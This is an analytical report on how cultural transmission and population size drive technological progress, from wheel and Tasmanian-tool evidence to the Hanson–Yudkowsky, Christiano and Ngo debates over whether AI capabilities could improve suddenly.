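Inventors rarely search at random. They can start from something that works and change it a little, and bows may have improved this way. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. But small changes can also interact. Saral and colleagues note that adjusting a bowstring to make the arrow faster may increase vibration and leave the bow worse overall.

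The Lille team chose a simple wheel partly because, if people cannot work out how two factors affect a wheel, they are unlikely to work out the many factors that affect a bow. This is a fair argument about unaided intuition, but it applies less well to engineers, who can test one part at a time, measure its vibration and calculate how it will affect the rest.

Even engineers inherit mistakes, though. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues describe an early aircraft turbine design in which the blades joined the disc too close to the hot part of the blade. The disc overheated, so engineers had to make it from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to fix the problem by moving the joint farther from the heat.

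The same researchers gave the wheel to 200 people, some with a theory and some without. None of the 40 people without a theory had worked out both factors after five tries. Of those given the correct theory, 45% could state it afterwards. But 30% of those given a misleading theory repeated it, even though they had seen accurate speeds for all their own wheels. People given the correct theory, or one that covered only the moment of inertia, did somewhat better on the final wheel than people given none. A good theory can therefore be passed on and can help, but the chains in Lille had few good theories to pass on and a poor way of getting rid of bad ones.

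The wheel experiments also start after the hardest part of an invention is over. Participants receive a working device and a fixed goal, and they get an exact score within moments. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which describes a basket-making experiment, suggests that causal reasoning allowed beginners to plan and build a basket in the first place. Saral and colleagues accept that their task does not cover using an old device for a new purpose or combining ideas from different fields, and that creating new technology may demand more reasoning than refining existing technology.

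Faster wheels also don't prove that a chain has gone beyond what one person could achieve, which is part of the definition of cumulative culture. Some critics want researchers to compare each chain with a single person who has as much time as the whole chain. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) reply in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* that this comparison is not straightforward either, because a lone learner remembers every earlier try but may lose interest.

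### When conditions change

Bitter manioc is a starchy root that can release cyanide. People in the Amazon make it safe by grating, washing and cooking it in a long series of steps. Like the cooks who add wood ash to corn meal, they can follow the steps without knowing why they work. A cook who leaves out a step may notice nothing wrong, because low doses of cyanide can take a long time to cause visible harm. This makes trial and error much harder than with a wheel, whose speed appears on a screen at once.

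Copying the steps works as long as the root, the equipment and the water supply stay the same. Suppose a family moves somewhere with too little water for all the washing. If they know the aim is to remove a poison, they can look for another way to remove it and check whether it has worked. If they know only the steps, they have to guess which ones they can change.

O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, make a similar point about teaching. A learner who watches someone gut one fish may not know which other fish the method suits. With language, the teacher can state a general rule, such as "this works for all flatfish." If the teacher also explains why the method works, the learner can use that reason to decide what to do with a kind of fish that nobody has tried. They believe that people's habit of giving each other reasons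 drove the very rapid innovation of roughly the last 12,000 years. Nobody can observe when that habit began, so its role in the speed-up is still conjecture.

The two experiments by Saral and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens to a copied technique when the goal changes. The best fast wheel had its top, right, bottom and left weights at positions 5, 3, 1 and 1, counting outward from the hub. The best slow wheel, which had a heavier weight on the right, had them at 11, 6, 12 and 8. A chain that had perfected the fast wheel would have inherited almost the worst starting point for a slow one, while anybody who understood the moment of inertia would have moved the weights outward on the first try. New participants who knew they were dealing with a wheel did adjust their first arrangements to the goal, tending to shift the weight towards the downhill side for speed and the uphill side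 for slowness. These intuitions were sensible but too vague to increase their final earnings.

Understanding can also make failures useful. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022) asked people to design virtual arrowheads, with a top score of about 1,000. In the second of three rounds, people who worked alone averaged 626, those who could see only designs worse than their own averaged 638, and those who could see better ones averaged 822. Yet computer simulations showed that simple rules could use the bad examples to improve designs in the third round. A person can copy a success knowing only that it worked, but to learn from a failure they have to infer which part of the design was at fault and what to do instead.

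Scientists and engineers do this all the time, and they often pass on the explanation as well as the device. They can use the explanation to predict the result of an untested case, and then check the prediction. Selective copying can improve a wheel, and probably a bow, without a correct theory. The wheel experiments give no reason to think that selective copying could replace theory where each test takes years, or where almost every untested design would fail.

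## Tasmania and other isolated populations: does progress depend on the number of minds?

In the wheel experiments, each person learned from a single predecessor, but in ordinary life people can often choose whom to copy. The best net-maker among fifty is probably better than the best among five. The pace of progress might therefore depend on how many people can learn from one another, even if none of them is especially clever. The best-known case is Tasmania, where rising seas cut a few thousand people off from everyone else for about ten thousand years.

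Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Aboriginal Tasmanians lost some of their most complex skills because they were isolated. Their ancestors probably walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the land bridge, creating a strait that eventually grew to 200 km wide. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived on the island. Henrich puts their toolkit at about 24 items, including one-piece spears and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, such as boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn-bark canoes.

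Some of the difference seems to have arisen after the separation. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones also became rarer, and by about 3,800 years ago they had disappeared from sites all over the island. Stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer.

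Henrich's explanation for this assumes that Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose descendants still live on the island, had the same mental abilities as everyone else but fewer people to learn from. Some earlier writers had instead seen evidence of mental decline, and one archaeologist wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind", but Henrich rejects that idea.

### How a smaller group could lose a skill

Henrich's model follows the average level of one skill, such as making nets, in a group of N learners. It uses two quantities that have nothing to do with the α and β in the equation for the pace of progress. Here α is the amount of skill that a learner typically loses in copying, and β is the spread of learners' results. The model works like this:

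1. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group.
2. Most learners end up worse than that person, by about α. A few do better through luck or a successful experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, whose average is 0.577β above its peak. The learners' new average is therefore the best person's skill, minus α, plus 0.577β.
3. In a group whose skills follow the same kind of curve, the best of N people is on average β · ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

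Putting the last two steps together gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if the group is large enough for its best member to make up for what learners lose in copying. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 7 and β is 1, N* is e^6.423, or about 616. A harder skill, with α at 8, needs about 1,670 learners. The table shows the change per generation for both skills, in units of β:

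| Number of learners | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for any given skill. This excludes children, older people unlikely to take up new practices, and one sex, because men and women did different work. With 800 learners, the easier skill keeps improving while the harder one declines. That would explain how stone tools could improve while other technology disappeared. It would also explain why nobody permanently revived the lost skills. An inventive person might rediscover one, but copying errors would gradually degrade it again.

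These values of α are only illustrations, and nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Tonga, where women were learning a weaving technique that had died out after European contact. Weavers had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that a researcher named Bell estimated α and β from the learners' results and found that the skill could plausibly decline if the teachers were not good enough.

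Because N enters through its logarithm, each doubling of the group adds the same amount, 0.69β, whether the group grows from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. If learners copied more accurately and α fell by 0.69β, the group would gain just as much without any extra people. Skills also tend to become harder to copy as they become more elaborate. If this raises α, improvement eventually stops, but a larger group reaches a more advanced skill before it does.

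### Did Tasmanians lose complex skills?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the model and the history. They note that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving up bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, mined and distributed ochre, and passed on a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. Vaesen and colleagues argue that many of these were harder to learn than making a bone point. If copying errors had been destroying the most difficult skills, bone-point making should not have been among the first skills lost.

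This objection is serious because the model predicts which skills a shrinking group should lose, not just that it should lose some. Henrich has a partial answer. Wear marks suggest that people used some bone tools to make warm clothing, so a simple tool may have disappeared along with a more complex craft. The Tasmanians whom Europeans described wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bodies, while people in southern Australia had possum-skin cloaks. But the older Tasmanian clothes have not survived, so this explanation is an inference.

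The evidence about fishing can also be read in other ways. One archaeologist has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, although Henrich replies that seal bones continue in later layers while fish bones do not. European visitors recorded that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish and refused it when offered. That fits a change of taste or a taboo at least as well as a failure to pass on a technique. Henrich himself says that Tasmanians "lost, or never developed" boomerangs and many of the other missing tools.

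Climate by itself is a poor explanation for why the Tasmanians lacked these tools. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where it is colder and people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, barbed fishing spears, several kinds of net and sewn-bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they exchanged techniques with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools for getting food. But a few chosen cases cannot establish that the number of learners was the cause.

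The dispute over the model depends on whom people copy. If children learn only from their own parents, an exceptional net-maker elsewhere on the island doesn't affect what they learn, and population size has no effect. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people in small societies said they had learned mostly from a parent. Henrich had already considered the case where people copy the best person only some of the time. In his model, this makes the change per generation smaller but leaves the critical population the same.

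Henrich and colleagues add that these surveys may record only where people first learned a skill. The Aka, who hunt and gather in central Africa, say that they learned most skills from a parent. Yet young men also learn from great elephant hunters, and the Aka have recently taken up the crossbow, which they cannot all have learned from their parents. It therefore seems unlikely that they learn from parents alone. But Vaesen and colleagues also object that people who have lost their experts can practise more, and this reply does not address that. The model treats the loss in copying as fixed, but a community that valued a skill might spend more time teaching it.

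Henrich and colleagues left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it. Other populations can provide a better test because researchers can compare many of them at once.

### Fishing tools on ten islands

Islands are useful for testing whether progress depends on the number of minds because the sea limits contact between them. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools from ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and their working parts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

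Islands with more people had more tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which is consistent with the number of tools growing with the logarithm of population. The pattern is loose. Yap had 43 kinds of tool and fewer than 5,000 people, while Manus had 28 and about 13,000. Yap had more contact with other islands, which may explain the difference, but ten islands are too few to be sure. The cause could also run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people.

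Studies on the continents disagree. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, across 40 small farming and herding societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that when the same researchers studied North American hunter-gatherers, toolkit richness was correlated with the risk of running out of food rather than with population size. People in riskier places may need more specialised tools regardless of how many people live there. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size.

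Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies used the wrong measure of population. The number of people who share knowledge should matter, and a census of one community does not show that. One data set treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups married one another and held rituals together. Groups in northern California traded so much that they used the same shell money. The census figures were also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the figures for 15 Californian groups with an earlier review of the historical evidence, and the two sources agreed on only one group. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gave 360 people and the other 3,900.

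Errors that large could easily hide a real effect, so the score of two out of eight is weak evidence against the theory. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can attribute any negative result to unmeasured contacts, they need to measure contacts before counting a positive result in the theory's favour, but they have rarely measured them so far.

### Groups of two, four and six

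In a laboratory, researchers can control how many people share ideas. In a 2024 experiment by Derex and colleagues, people combined simple items into tools, and tools into virtual totem poles. They could look up how others in their group had made something. The 38 groups of four scored higher than the 53 pairs. Groups of four also had twice as much total working time as pairs, so some of their advantage may have come from extra labour.

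Small groups can also lose technology they already have. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were shown how to make a simple tool and a complex one that brought a higher reward. Small groups were much more likely than larger ones to lose the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. Henrich believes something similar happened in Tasmania. However, *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that such experiments test whether groups keep a complex technology, and do not show that larger groups make technology more complex.

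Having more people to copy does not always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, successive generations made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew farther over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's work. People who saw more predecessors' work had better designs available, but may not have been able to remember enough of them to pick out the best parts. Henrich's model assumes that learners can find the best example and attend to it, which is harder when there are more examples.

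Too much contact within a group can also limit progress. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, compared groups of the same size with different connections. As Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes the experiment, 144 students in groups of six used six ingredients to look for a cure for an imaginary virus. The best treatments depended on two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups everyone always saw everyone else's results, while in others people saw only their own subgroup's results. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58% found the most complex treatments with partial connection, and none did with full connection.

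The likely reason is that people who can all see the same early success tend to copy it and stop looking elsewhere. A group that settles on one of the two discoveries never makes the other, so it can't combine the two. Subgroups can follow different paths and combine their results later. With only 24 groups and a puzzle designed to reward this, we can't infer from the experiment how much separation is best in real life, but it does show that more contact can be worse.

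Among some hunter-gatherers, knowledge is similarly scattered across camps that meet from time to time. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants in one study area, and that no individual there knew all of them.

### Kremer's five regions

Henrich's model is about keeping and improving one skill. The economist Michael Kremer made a broader argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose each person has a small chance of coming up with a useful idea, whatever the size of the population. Since everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast, and all of them benefit. In its simplest form:

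growth of technology = g · population

The constant g is each person's contribution. The equation is a special case of the report's equation for the pace of progress, with population as the research effort, λ = 1 and a difficulty exponent of 0. Kremer also assumes that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until food ran short. The population growth rate then rises in proportion to population. Estimates of world population roughly fit this pattern from prehistory until the 1960s. Growth has slowed since, which Kremer attributes to people having fewer children as they become richer.

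Kremer also used the end of the ice age as a natural experiment. When the seas rose, they separated five regions that had presumably had similar technology. The regions with more land could support more people, so they should have had more ideas and, by about 1500, more people on each square kilometre. Kremer's figures for that date are:

| Region | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 407 million | 4.85 |
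| The Americas | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0 | 0 |

The order is mostly as predicted, and the isolated population on Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out. But the range for Tasmania overlaps the figure for Australia, so only three of the five places are clearly in order, along with Flinders Island, which is too small to be much of a test. Population density is also a rough measure of technology because it also depends on the land, and much of Australia is desert.

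A larger problem is that the amount of land affects more than the number of inventors. Europe, Asia and Africa together had more wild species suitable for farming than the Americas or Australia, including most of the large animals that people have domesticated. That alone could have produced denser populations and more technology. Ideas also spread slowly within regions, often taking centuries to move between China and Spain. If population size were decisive, the Industrial Revolution would have been more likely to begin in China than in Britain. Kremer's comparison is consistent with the idea that more people produce more ideas, but it cannot establish how strong the effect is because the five regions differ in so many other ways.

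The assumption that g stays constant is also doubtful today, because in many fields ideas have become harder to find.

### What a second population would add

Doubling a large population makes technology grow twice as fast in Kremer's model, but it has a much smaller effect in Henrich's. If ten million people are already learning a skill with α at 7 and β at 1, another ten million raise the skill's rate of improvement by only about 7%. The results differ because Henrich's learners all work on the same skill and only the best of them matters, while Kremer's inventors have different ideas that all add to the total. The second population would therefore add much more by working on problems that the first had neglected than by competing to be best at the same ones.

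Neither model requires anyone in the second population to be cleverer than a human. This makes the case for a digital population easier to defend than the case for a digital genius. Millions of AI systems, each no more capable than an ordinary researcher, might still find things that existing researchers had not had time to look for.

They would have to share what they found and learn what people already knew. For ten thousand years, people 200 km from Tasmania used hundreds of kinds of tool, but no one on the island benefited from them. People in the Americas domesticated maize and potatoes, which farmers in Europe could not grow until ships crossed the Atlantic. The same ships brought the diseases and conquest that killed much of the American population. Separated populations can learn a great deal from each other once they make contact. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* reports that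 laboratory groups that developed ideas separately and then pooled them made successful combinations that fully connected groups did not find.

Digital systems that had learned from the same human writing would at first have much less to teach each other than two peoples separated by an ocean. Henrich's equation multiplies the logarithm of N by β, the spread of learners' results. If every copy of a system drew the same conclusions from the same evidence, β would be zero, and a million copies would improve a skill no faster than one. The copies would need to try different things or have different experiences for their number to make much difference.

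## What the human precedent implies for a machine

Many forecasts about AI start from human evolution. Over a few million years, a short time for evolution, one line of apes went from simple tools to spacecraft while its closest relatives changed little. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest change in an AI system might too, and technological progress could then suddenly accelerate. The comparison depends on why humans pulled ahead and whether the same causes apply to AI.

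### A small change in brains

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how quickly an AI system could improve itself. "Foom" is their word for very fast improvement.

In one post, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched the history of the universe without ever seeing intelligence, and who are now looking at the first humans. One expects brains and language to produce complicated machines within centuries. The other wrongly doubts this, citing accurate facts: evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to build anything complicated, animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing better, and these humans have so far made only hand axes.

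The believer's explanation is abstraction. Evolution has to test each variant on living animals, but a brain that has tried a few designs can infer something about designs it hasn't tried. The sceptic then asks why chimpanzees, if they share 95% of their genes with humans, aren't 95% as good at exchanging ideas. The believer offers several guesses, such as a critical threshold or a feedback between abilities, and admits that the causes are hard to separate. The story is a good warning against dismissing a forecast because nothing like it has happened before. But it can't be used to estimate how likely a sudden change in AI is, since many forecasts of unprecedented events turn out to be wrong.

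In the next post, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how gradual change can have a sudden effect. Physicists built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Enrico Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this threshold between layers 56 and 57. Layer 57 was much like the others, but adding it made the reaction self-sustaining.

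The spread of a skill can have a similar threshold. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that everyone who has a skill teaches two people, and each of them copies it correctly with probability p. Each skilled person then produces 2p others on average:

- If p is 0.49, the average is 0.98, and about 50 people ever have the skill before it dies out.
- If p is 0.51, the average is 1.02, and the expected number of skilled people grows by 2% per generation. After 350 generations it has grown about a thousandfold.

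A small improvement in copying could therefore have allowed traditions that kept disappearing to spread instead. This would explain how human abilities could have jumped without anyone becoming more intelligent.

Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because they could not copy what humans had. Useful genes cannot easily cross between species, so better brains spread only as humans spread. Among humans, inventions also spread by imitation and communication. The first farmers and the first industrialists therefore gained a smaller lead over other people than the first humans did over chimpanzees.

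Hanson cites Douglas Engelbart as an innovator who did not pull ahead. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few brilliant ones.

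Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because a computer mouse is nothing like a bigger prefrontal cortex. He argued that an AI system could rewrite the software it thinks with, an improvement that humans could not install in their own heads. Hanson asked why other AI systems would not soon copy that improvement.

They were partly arguing about different things. Hanson's point implies a limit on how far one innovator can get ahead of the rest, but not on how fast they all advance. If AI systems quickly copied each other's improvements, no single system might keep a lead, yet technology as a whole would advance faster than it would without the copying. People could also benefit from much of the result without becoming more intelligent themselves, for example by taking a medicine that an AI system has designed.

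### What evolution was selecting for

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson in defending gradual progress. A "takeoff" is the transition from today's AI to systems far more capable than people. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, so even this gradual path would be extremely fast by historical standards. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

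In 2018 Christiano argued that the human case was sudden because evolution had selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for technological ability. Some simple change might have made them much better at science or at accumulating culture, but evolution does not select for benefits to distant descendants. Selection for passing on knowledge was also weak, because it helps the group much more than the individual who does it. Similarly, someone who breeds horses for colour might suddenly get a fast one. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so his argument implies that it should rise gradually, as speed does in horses bred for speed.

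Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he splits it into two claims. He is 50% confident in the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% confident in the second, that people will keep finding all the simple but powerful changes to AI. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that the first claim is almost certainly true, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. If so, the argument depends on whether AI developers would overlook something equally important.

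Ngo also considers why no other species has advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He gives three possible explanations, with a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% | Sudden gains are more likely |
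| Evolution did not select for cultural skills directly | 45% | Gradual gains are more likely |
| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without human-level general and social skills | 15% | Sudden gains are more likely |

The first explanation fits the finding that a small gain in copying accuracy can double how long a tradition lasts. The value of culture would then rise steeply once other abilities had made copying reliable. The second fits the fact that language is useless to an animal with nobody to talk to, and risky if the speaker may be lying. But many animals have evolved to help each other despite such problems, often starting among relatives. Ngo gives the second explanation so much weight mainly because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years. The third would apply if, for example, an infant's ability to learn language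 depended on other mental skills that had to evolve first.

Ngo gives the first and third explanations a combined 55%, so he leans slightly towards causes that could also produce sudden gains in AI. He calls the numbers very rough, and they are best read as a sign of how little anyone knows.

Developers might miss something important, as they have before. Ngo notes that researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers also understand AI systems less well than engineers understand most machines, because a training program sets the numerical values inside the network. They may not be able to specify the ability they want, and may have to train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skill carries over. In that case they would be selecting for something slightly different from usefulness, as evolution did.

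A late discovery could also have a larger effect than an early one. If an idea makes computing power more productive, its benefit grows with the amount of computing power available when somebody finds it. But if ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power smooths out progress even when ideas arrive unevenly. Ngo suspects that AI has moved towards the first case but is very uncertain.

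Yudkowsky gave Christiano a different answer in 2021. He argued that evolution did not select for nuclear engineering, but few genetic changes to an ape produced a mind that could do it. Some small changes in design therefore bring large gains in general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is a fair inference about brains, but it doesn't establish that AI development will involve such a change, or that developers will reach it before less general systems have transformed much of the economy.

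### Starting with human culture

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that human development would have been more gradual if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from. If early humans had lived next to a species that already had farming, medicine and writing, any slight improvement in their ability to learn would have helped them at once. But the first good learners had little to learn, so improvements in learning could have built up for a long time without much visible effect.

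Unlike early humans, AI systems have another intelligent species to learn from. A developer can train a system on centuries of science in a few months, and a system that understands a little more of it becomes a little more useful. As Ngo pointed out, people can also do the parts of a job that the system can't yet do, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself to survive. Both differences make gradual progress more likely and make the long, slow start of human history a poor guide to AI.

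Inheriting so much knowledge at once also uses up an advantage that humans had, the chance to progress quickly by learning what others already know. A country that builds factories from other countries' designs can grow faster than one that has to invent its own, but only until it catches up. An AI system may likewise advance quickly from school mathematics to graduate mathematics because people have already written down the answers, so its speed over that stretch is weak evidence of its speed afterwards. In the equation for the pace of progress, the system is first catching up with A, the existing level of technology. To raise A, it has to do research, which gets harder for it as it does for everyone else.

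Some catching up may remain even for a system that has read everything, because no scientist knows every field, just as no individual among the BaYaka knew all of their medicinal plants. Such a system could make discoveries without new experiments by connecting, for example, results in chemistry with problems in medicine, at least until the easy connections ran out.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI would develop smoothly. He argued that human history contained a threshold nobody would have predicted, and that people expect the history of AI to be simpler only because they don't know it yet. This is a good reason to allow for surprises, but it doesn't indicate where a threshold might be, so we can't use it to estimate how fast AI will improve.

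### Passing on what one generation learned

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human speed-up had a specific cause that does not apply to AI. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives but pass on only their genes, so almost all of that learning is lost when they die. In his view, humans sped up once they could pass on even a small part of what they had learned.

Pope estimates the size of the effect. Suppose that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

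2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it passes on about 126,000 adjustments in the time evolution takes one step. Culture could therefore advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The exact figure means little, because the ten-thousandth is a guess and an adjustment in a brain is a different kind of thing from a change in genes. AI developers put most of their computing power into training a few large models and keep what those models learn, rather than deleting it after billions of learning steps and keeping only a slight change to the starting design. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable waste left to eliminate, so eliminating waste shouldn't produce a jump of that size. He does think AI could speed up suddenly by doing AI research or by gathering new data for itself.

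Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, replied that nobody understands the human case well enough to say this. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned. Young animals imitate their parents, and about 10% of the cells in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another monkey do the same. Kulveit asked why evolution had not already led animals to pass on more knowledge if that was an easy gain.

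Kulveit's alternative is that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread faster than people forgot them. Our ancestors might have been able to copy one another long before there was anything worth copying. Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting one exact string of 128 ones and zeros gives an ancestor a large advantage. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings, so even a perfect mimic would gain nothing until somebody found the right one, and then everything would change quickly. If human history went like that, sudden jumps in AI would be more plausible.

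Kulveit adds that culture has shaped human genes over roughly ten thousand generations. Children's exceptional ability to absorb knowledge may therefore be a result of culture rather than what started it.

Pope can answer part of this. Young monkeys learn much less by imitation than humans learn through speech, and the experiment with the three-stage box suggests that chimpanzees rarely build on what they copy. He could defend a narrower claim, that humans were the first to keep improving what earlier generations had learned. But to rule out a similar speed-up in AI, he needs to know what caused the human one, and Kulveit is right that the evidence doesn't settle that.

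AI may also waste more learning than Pope allows for. Kulveit noted that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, forgot what a user had explained to it once the user opened a new chat. What a system works out in one conversation helps the next only if somebody saves it. If developers found a reliable way for a system to keep what millions of its copies learned each day, they would remove a loss similar to the one Pope thinks held animals back.

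### Is intelligence in the brain or in civilisation?

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, made the cultural argument against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", which includes books, computers, mathematics and other people. In his view, a clever person who grew up alone in a jungle would achieve little. He concluded that better brains alone would not accelerate progress much, because the rest of the system would limit what they could do. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

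Chollet's evidence included children who had grown up without human contact and never acquired normal language. Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly if a child sees nothing. Every ancestor grew up with light, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it. Every ancestor also grew up among people, so the children's case doesn't show that no mind could reason without such an upbringing.

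They also disagreed about genius. Chollet argued that if intelligence determined power, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that even Einstein's brain was almost the same as everyone else's. Suppose an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or about one in a thousand, would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to refine the combination. Nearly everyone must therefore share any complicated mental machinery. The differences between people are small compared with those between people and chimpanzees, and we can learn little from them about what a different kind of mind could do.

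A further objection of Chollet's was that no intelligence is truly general, because a theorem shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. It can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails alternate. These methods can help only because the past has some bearing on the future in our world. This answers the theorem, but leaves open how much data a general reasoner would need for a hard problem.

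Chollet's boldest claim was that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI research. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had no faster computers. He guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold, compared with fivefold at most if only the computers became a thousand times faster. If each doubling gave the same proportional gain, doubling thinking speed would make research about 48% faster, and doubling computer speed would make it at most about 17% faster. Nobody had measured either figure, but the position is reasonable, because an input can speed up research even when it is not the only thing holding it back.

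The jungle example is consistent with this. Like the example of Franklin's crew in the Arctic, it shows that a brain without a civilisation achieves little. Chollet needed to prove that a better brain within a civilisation would add little, and the jungle example doesn't show that.

It is harder to answer his argument that physics, mathematics and medicine advance at a steady rate, with no sign of an explosion. Yudkowsky largely agreed about recent decades but blamed human bureaucracy, which he thought a single AI system could avoid. If Yudkowsky is right, replacing human institutions could speed up progress a lot. But if science is steady because discoveries are getting harder, AI systems will face the same difficulty and need ever more research effort to overcome it.

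### Data as the limit

The essay *Limits to Learning*, published on the online forum LessWrong, takes the cultural account further by dividing learning into three speeds. Evolution is the slowest, learning during a lifetime is much faster, and imitating what others have already worked out is faster still. Once there is nobody left to imitate, a learner has to go back to trial and error. According to the essay, this applies to AI as much as to people. Data from the world limits learning, and more thinking about the same data brings diminishing returns.

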